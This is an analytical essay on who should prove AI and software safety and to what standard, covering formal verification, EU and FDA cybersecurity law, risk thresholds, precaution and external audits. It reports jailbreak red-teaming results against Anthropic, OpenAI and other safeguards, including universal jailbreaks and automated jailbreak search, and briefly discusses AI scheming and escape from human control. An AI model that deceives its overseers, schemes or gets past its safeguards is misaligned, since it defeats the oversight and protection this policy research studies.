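Formal verification can support an absence claim. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Researchers wrote a proof of roughly 200,000 lines that its code, then about 8,700 lines long, enforces a policy on which programs may read or change which data. The proof covers every possible input to the formal model, including attacks nobody has imagined.

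seL4's confidentiality theorem also depends on assumptions, including that the hardware behaves as the model describes, and it excludes information that leaks through timing. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a processor weakness that lets an attacker infer secrets from small differences in how long operations take. Böhme counts this as a violation of seL4's confidentiality guarantee. The theorem still held, because it had never covered timing, but a customer who took it to mean that secrets couldn't leak would have been wrong.

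Experience with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, suggests that proofs are worth having anyway, and that their assumptions and the parts they don't cover are the right places to look for errors. *The HACMS program* describes how John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, Regehr's tool had found none of the errors in CompCert's verified middle section that it had found in every other compiler.

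### From users to makers

Most software never receives this kind of proof. Dekker, who took part in a Dutch investigation of software failures, explains that testing and repair cost money, so commercial makers decide for themselves when a product is secure enough to sell. Customers must then install fixes and live with the remaining uncertainty. In December 2019, Citrix disclosed a flaw in its software, which many organisations used for remote access, and published steps to reduce the danger. A month later, the Dutch cybersecurity agency advised companies to switch the software off, so customers had to work without it.

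The EU's Cyber Resilience Act shifts responsibility for security to the makers of most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It entered into force in December 2024, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to ensure their products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, provide a level of security appropriate to the risk, test their products regularly, and document how they comply. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* notes that some products may need an assessment by an outside body before sale, but most makers can assess their own.

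The word "known" makes the requirement about vulnerabilities practical. No maker could show that a large program has no flaws, but an inspector can check whether a product contains a flaw listed in a public database. However, a maker who avoids looking for flaws will know of fewer, so the duty to test matters.

Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* rules, a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must:

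- send an early warning within 24 hours;
- send a full notification within 72 hours;
- send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

The same first two deadlines apply to severe security incidents, with a final report due within a month. According to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026), companies had previously disclosed flaws mainly through voluntary schemes. The new duty also covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026), but it depends on what the maker knows. Makers don't have to search their old products for flaws, according to Addleshaw Goddard, although a customer's complaint or a news report can start the reporting period. Outsiders will therefore still discover many of the flaws, but makers can no longer keep an attack secret.

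American law requires more of medical device makers. Under a change Congress made to the law in December 2022, a maker seeking to sell a device that can connect to the internet must have processes that provide "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". It must also give the FDA a list of the device's software components, so that hospitals and regulators can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. The FDA considers that a device without appropriate cybersecurity can't be adequately safe and effective. Morgan Lewis (2025) explains that the agency can refuse to authorise a device on these grounds.

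The maker must therefore persuade a regulator before sale, whereas most makers under the European act will certify themselves. Neither law requires makers to state a probability of attack. The American duty concerns the maker's processes, so a single successful attack wouldn't prove a violation. A missing component list would prove one, and is much easier to check. The duties in the statute are binding, but the FDA's detailed guidance of February 2026 is only a recommendation.

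### Safeguards against AI misuse

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check conversations. A jailbreak is a way to get past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Since anyone can attack a public chatbot, developers and governments have begun to publish how hard people tried to defeat the safeguards.

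In Anthropic's first bounty for its "constitutional classifiers", a set of filters, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak, VentureBeat reports. If the exponential model holds, this supports the claim that people of similar skill would need an average of at least 1,000 hours to find one.

A crowd can put in a thousand hours quickly. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams won a total of $55,000, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. If each participant spent three hours, the total would be more than 1,000 hours, so the two results are compatible. A popular model has millions of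 users, although few of them are trying to break it.

Anthropic later tested a new generation of filters with 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports this as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, or about 1 in 200,000. That rate is useful for comparing filters under similar attack, but it isn't the chance that the next attack will succeed, because someone who knows the method that worked can reuse it until Anthropic fixes the vulnerability.

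Comparisons can also answer Herley's challenge. Anthropic reports that its first filters cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. If the two rates had been equal, the claim that the filters help against those attacks would have been false. The result doesn't show that the filters are necessary, or that they would stop attacks outside the set.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are more independent. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system for biological misuse, and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. The UK government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Some of the difference may reflect what other people had published, because the 10-minute attack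 used a weakness that was already public, while the longer one required a new discovery. The seven-hour attack would also take only minutes to repeat if it leaked.

The results vary widely. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, gives a range of about 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models from different companies. AISI found much less progress outside biological misuse, and little sign that more capable models resist attack better. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its trained refusals with little effort and switch off any filters, and the developer can't recall the copies. A bound on the effort needed to defeat one company's safeguards therefore doesn't carry over to another company, another harm or another form of release.

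Measurements in expert hours may also become obsolete. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can search for jailbreaks, an attacker's computing budget may matter more than their skill, so a claim about effort should state both the skill and the computing budget an attack requires.

Developers often respond to such findings by changing the safeguards, and somebody then has to show that the change worked. In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final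 version. The independent evidence therefore covered only safeguards that OpenAI had already replaced, and the public had to rely on OpenAI's own assurance that the new ones worked.

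## Who should have to prove what about AI, and to what level

Nobody outside OpenAI had verified the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, and no rule made that gap count against the company. A different rule could have kept the model off the market until someone outside the company had checked them. The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing, and the standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough. The burden matters because developers hold most of the evidence about their models and have little reason to share it when a lack of evidence works in their favour.

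### Three ways to assign the burden

Under the strictest arrangement, the developer must prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet it, whereas AI companies mainly govern themselves. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments likewise decide how much harm from AI to tolerate and that developers produce the safety cases.

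*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends this arrangement with an argument from international law. In 1995, the International Court of Justice declined to reopen a case that New Zealand had brought over French nuclear tests. Judge Weeramantry dissented, reasoning that when damage may be irreversible, the party causing the threat should carry the burden of proof because it may hold most of the information. That description fits AI developers well, although intelligence agencies know more than they do about who is trying to build a biological weapon.

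For most ordinary products, a regulator or an injured person has to prove that something was wrong. Even so, courts can require more of companies than their industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards, such as NIST's framework for AI, may already count in court as evidence of what is reasonable. But a court normally acts after the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

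A third arrangement shifts the duty once a model crosses a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Unless the developer rebuts that presumption, it must assess and reduce the model's risks. Computing power is easy to measure, even before training ends, but it is a weak indicator of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends it only as a first filter. The EU duty is also weaker than a duty to prove safety, since the developer still proposes its own criterion for acceptable risk.

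A deadline can move the burden of proof back again. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The developer would benefit whenever CAISI was short of staff. If release had to wait for the evaluation, a staff shortage would delay the developer, giving it a reason to help CAISI finish.

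### Deriving the standard of proof

Suppose a regulator must either release a model now or delay it. Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the model is safe, meaning that its true risk is below the agreed limit. Let L be the cost of releasing a model that is not safe, and B the cost of delaying one that is. Releasing the model has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and delaying it has an expected cost of pB. Release is the better choice when

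(1 − p)L < pB,

which rearranges to

p > L/(L + B).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| Cost of a wrong release, compared with a wrong delay | Required probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as high | 91% |
| 19 times as high | 95% |
| 99 times as high | 99% |
| 1 million times as high | 99.9999% |

Civil courts that decide on the balance of probabilities in effect treat both errors as equally bad. The old legal maxim that ten guilty people should escape rather than one innocent person suffer implies a 91% threshold for conviction. The 95% that scientists habitually use is right only if a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a wrong delay, and few people who use it have made that comparison. A statistical confidence level also differs from p, which has to allow for unrealistic tests and broken checks as well as bad luck.

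Deciding who should supply L and B is harder. Suppose a faulty release would cause $10 billion of harm, and a delay would cost $100 million. Society should require 99% confidence. But if the developer is worth only $1 billion, it can't lose more than that, so it would calculate a threshold of only 91%. Legal limits on liability have a similar effect. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident, and Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't reduce the actual risk.

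A developer can provide evidence about a model's benefit (B), since it knows what customers would pay for the model, but it has a reason to exaggerate that figure and to understate the harm the model could cause (L). A regulator is better placed to estimate L, with help from experts on threats such as disease and cyberattacks. Neither has much authority to decide how many delayed cures would balance a death from misuse. A legislature, or a body it has authorised, should decide that before the test results are known, so that nobody can adjust the trade-off to fit them.

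The formula also oversimplifies the choice, because a regulator can often ask for three more months of testing, which costs much less than cancelling a product. B is then smaller and the required probability is higher. A developer that wants a lower standard has to show that even a short delay would be expensive.

### Ways to set the acceptable level

A standard of proof sets how sure a regulator should be that the risk is below the limit. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and other industries have done so in several ways.

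Many use fixed numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and Behrens and Özcan give these examples:

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | A large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
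| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10 people | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 1 billion per year |

The Dutch rule is disproportionately strict about large accidents. If an accident would kill a hundred times as many people, its permitted probability is 10,000 times lower, so the expected number of deaths from it must be a hundred times lower. Most regulators seem to have copied their figures from other industries or countries, which gives consistency but doesn't justify the original figure.

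British nuclear regulators combine fixed limits with the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. They treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1 million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a monitoring system would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a benefit worth $500,000 a year. Under ALARP, the operator would have to install the system if it cost $600,000 a year, even though that is more than the benefit, but not if it cost $50 million.

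ALARP gives companies a reason to keep improving after they have met a fixed limit, and it makes them justify stopping. Critics say that it is vague, because "grossly disproportionate" has no fixed meaning, and that it can discourage innovation. It also becomes unworkable for the worst outcomes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* observes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite. No finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the developer would have to keep reducing the risk and could never release the model.

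Another method compares the new system with what people already use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a French transport principle that requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. This works for a railway signal that replaces an older one, but frontier models mostly add to existing risks instead of replacing them. AI developers also use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. As with marginal-risk clauses, every developer can pass this comparison while the total risk grows.

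Regulators can also weigh risk directly against benefit. The maritime industry worked out how much benefit to society, measured by company revenue, would outweigh one expected death. It used aviation as its model because aviation has good records and few accidents. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the benefit and harm, since a scientific discovery may earn its developer very little and a model that spreads disinformation may earn a lot.

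None of these methods is enough on its own for frontier AI. The best combination seems to be a fixed upper limit with ALARP applied below it, because the limit protects people from the worst trade-offs and ALARP maintains pressure to reduce risk further. The benefits should influence where the limit is set, but they should not justify exceeding it.

### Proposals for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a compromise between limits on risk and limits on capability. Risk is what matters, but estimates of it are poor, and capability can be measured more reliably. Developers or regulators would first state how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

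Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of a successful biological attack. Analysts estimate that ten groups a year will try, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The model stays within the limit if it raises each group's chance to no more than about 11 in 100,000, so the capability threshold is help that makes success 11 times as likely. If there were 100 groups instead of ten, the threshold would be help that doubles the chance. The right threshold therefore depends heavily on how many groups will try, which testing the model cannot reveal.

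For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not to settle them alone. They would give the estimates more weight as methods improve. They also argue that regulators should ideally set the limits, since companies don't bear most of the harm.

Later work suggests that little of this has happened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on how well they defined the risk they would tolerate. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No developer expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public choose an acceptable failure rate for each high-risk use before engineers certify that a system meets it, and reports that no major jurisdiction has taken that first step. It adds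 that AI is entering work such as emergency response, where people used to act on instinct and never agreed on an acceptable failure rate, so one would have to be agreed on for the first time.

### Objections to a bounded risk

Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. A risk limit makes this worse by rewarding whoever produces a low estimate. But a word such as "low" relies on the same guesses as a number and makes them harder to find. It is better to publish ranges and the reasoning behind them. Koessler and colleagues also suggest having a different assessor estimate each step of an attack. Someone who estimates only how hard it is to acquire a pathogen has less opportunity to push the total risk estimate below the limit.

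Singhal makes a second complaint, that developers choose their own limits. This is a strong objection to current practice but a weak argument against stating a bounded risk, because a developer that promised no harm at all would still choose which harms to test for and what counted as a pass. If the developer publishes a numerical limit, a regulator can at least reject it.

Consent is a harder problem. Unlike climbers, who choose their risk, most people who would die in an engineered pandemic never agreed to the release of an AI model. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of risk, estimated in 1969 that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) uses Starr's work to argue that current AI governance efforts largely skip the discussion of how much risk the public will accept.

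Requiring everyone's consent would rule out power stations and airports too. Hansson proposed a more workable test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), which accepts a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Existing rules sometimes protect people who can't easily leave. For example, American limits for oil and gas facilities are stricter near schools, hospitals and prisons. Frontier AI currently does poorly on Hansson's test. An American regulator could represent American voters, but a pandemic would also kill people in countries that had no say and perhaps little share in the benefits. A strict limit reduces that unfairness but doesn't remove it.

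#### Extinction

Some people hold that no probability of human extinction is acceptable. Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues (2014) gave this view a mathematical form in *The Precautionary Principle*. They distinguish recoverable losses from ruin, which is permanent. If humanity faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin every year, it has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and over a long enough period ruin becomes almost certain. On this view, benefits can't offset the risk, because nobody would be left to enjoy them.

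The argument shows that a yearly limit is the wrong kind of limit for extinction, but not that the limit must be zero. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 in the first year and halves every year after that, the total over all time stays below 1 in 500. A regulator could therefore limit the whole industry's total risk and require the yearly risk to fall. A limit of zero can't guide a choice between real options, because refusing to build an AI system also leaves some chance of extinction, for example from a pandemic that the system might have helped to stop. And if extinction counts as infinitely bad, a 1 in 1 trillion chance of it is as unacceptable as a 1 in 2 chance, which hardly anyone believes.

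It is still very unclear how small the risk budget should be. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested roughly 0.25% for the total existential risk from AI, or about 20 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone alive. Extending the Dutch rule for nuclear accidents to 8 billion deaths gives a yearly limit of about 1 in 6 × 10^22, and no evidence could ever show that the risk is that low. Society has not agreed on a limit between these figures.

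In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. If they are right, such a system would exceed any risk limit that anyone has proposed. So although they are often grouped with people who demand zero risk, they disagree with developers mostly about the probability of catastrophe, not about how much risk to accept. They also doubt that evidence from weaker systems would carry over to the first system able to overpower humanity, when a mistake would leave no chance to try again. That doubt is a good reason to place the burden of proof on developers, since a long record with weaker systems could otherwise be accepted as evidence of safety.

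#### Aiming for zero

A final worry is that people who accept some harm stop trying to prevent it. Sweden's parliament rejected the idea of an acceptable number of road deaths in 1997, when it adopted Vision Zero, the goal that eventually nobody be killed or seriously injured in traffic. The policy assumes that drivers will make mistakes and expects road designers to keep those mistakes from being fatal, for example by putting barriers between opposing lanes.

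Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019. British road deaths also roughly halved over that period, so Vision Zero may explain only part of the fall. Sweden aimed for zero deaths without claiming to have reached it. Parliament set interim targets, including at most 220 deaths in 2020, and officials could measure progress against them. An AI developer can likewise aim for no harm, claim only the bound that its evidence supports, and tighten that bound over time. The danger that Vision Zero addresses arises when a company treats its limit as a permanent allowance, which is another reason to combine limits with ALARP.

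### Precaution and the cost of delay

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. In its weaker form, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A company could not, for instance, refuse to install filters because nobody had proved that its model could help a terrorist. This version is compatible with a bounded risk, and few people object to it.

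Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that governments should not authorise AI products until people fully understand their potential adverse effects, including any existential threat. If this rule were taken literally, no general-purpose model could pass, because nobody can show that a list of effects is complete. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected more broadly in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that inaction has dangers too, so a principle that forbids every serious risk forbids inaction as well as action.

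Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues against stopping AI because a halt would delay treatments for major diseases and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but these drawbacks are real, and the formula for the standard of proof can show how much they matter.

Suppose that delaying a model for a year would cause 600,000 deaths, about 1% of the world's yearly total, because medical advances would arrive later. Suppose also that a year's work would make a dangerous model safe, and that releasing a dangerous model would kill all 8.2 billion people. The regulator should then release the model now only if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 1 in 14,000. If the delay would cause 60 million deaths, roughly the number of people who die in a year, that threshold would be about 1 in 140. If a year's work would only halve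 the danger, the threshold would about double. Counting future generations would make the threshold far lower.

Even very optimistic assumptions about the benefits therefore leave a demanding standard for catastrophic risks, though the standard for smaller harms may be lower. If a medical chatbot would save many more patients than it injured, requiring 99.99% certainty before release would lead to more deaths. The case for precaution depends on how large and permanent the harm could be, so it would be a mistake to apply one standard of proof to all AI.

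### Who would check

Late in 2026, American politics moved towards outside checks on AI, but not towards a limit on risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed an accord with the White House. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed on December 3 to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31 to monitor the safety of their models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

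The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes. The published deadlines provide for checks on companies' controls but not for an outside judge of how much risk is acceptable. An auditor can report that a company followed its controls, and the company can still decide that the remaining risk is worth taking.

The companies will also hire the auditors who examine them. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what to examine, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Their possible remedies include pooled funding, a legal right to publish critical findings, and a list of auditors that a regulator manages and rotates. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government staff might do the work faster and more independently, since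 there are only about five frontier developers.

Independent auditors need access to more than a finished report, or they can do little more than comment on it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case recommend that the company write it, because the company takes responsibility for the release. The company should tell reviewers which decision the safety case supports, describe the system and its surroundings, and state which changes would invalidate the argument.

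Amodei's November proposals go further than the accord. They would legally require developers to assess risks, undergo outside testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with access like an employee's. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei writes that we can make risks very small but "can never reduce risks to precisely zero."

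The power to block matters most because it would give an outsider the final decision. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that the government should be able to block the release of models that present unacceptable risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also asks each frontier developer to have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of its tests and risk reports. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) accepts that transparency alone isn't enough, and says that complying with a federal law should not by itself protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. Congress may adopt none of this. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

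In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they would shift more of the effort there. Resilience lowers L in the formula. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week loses less when an AI-assisted attack shuts down its computers, whichever model the attacker used. This protection doesn't depend on a developer's honesty or on a correct list of hazards. But it moves part of the cost from developers to hospitals and taxpayers, and it would help little against a system that had already escaped human control, so it complements a burden of proof on developers but can't replace it.

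Greenblatt doubts that developers could meet a strict burden in time. If companies build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, Greenblatt gives them less than a 20% chance of producing a convincing safety case that existential risk is as low as 0.25%. They would need to protect the model from the best-equipped state hackers, which may be impossible in that time. They would also have to rule out scheming. Even if nearly all the evidence turned out well, Greenblatt might still see a 3% chance that the model was scheming, and other safeguards would have to cut the resulting risk twelvefold to reach 0.25%.

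Greenblatt also expects companies to carry on without such a safety case, because pausing for several years would end their chance of competing. Greenblatt thinks the more careful ones often should carry on, so that they can reduce the danger from the rest. On this view, researchers should concentrate on finding clear evidence of danger, which might persuade governments to act. That may be the best plan while the burden of proof is voluntary. But the competitive pressure is also an argument for a binding rule, since a company that stops because it can't prove safety loses much less if its competitors have to stop too.
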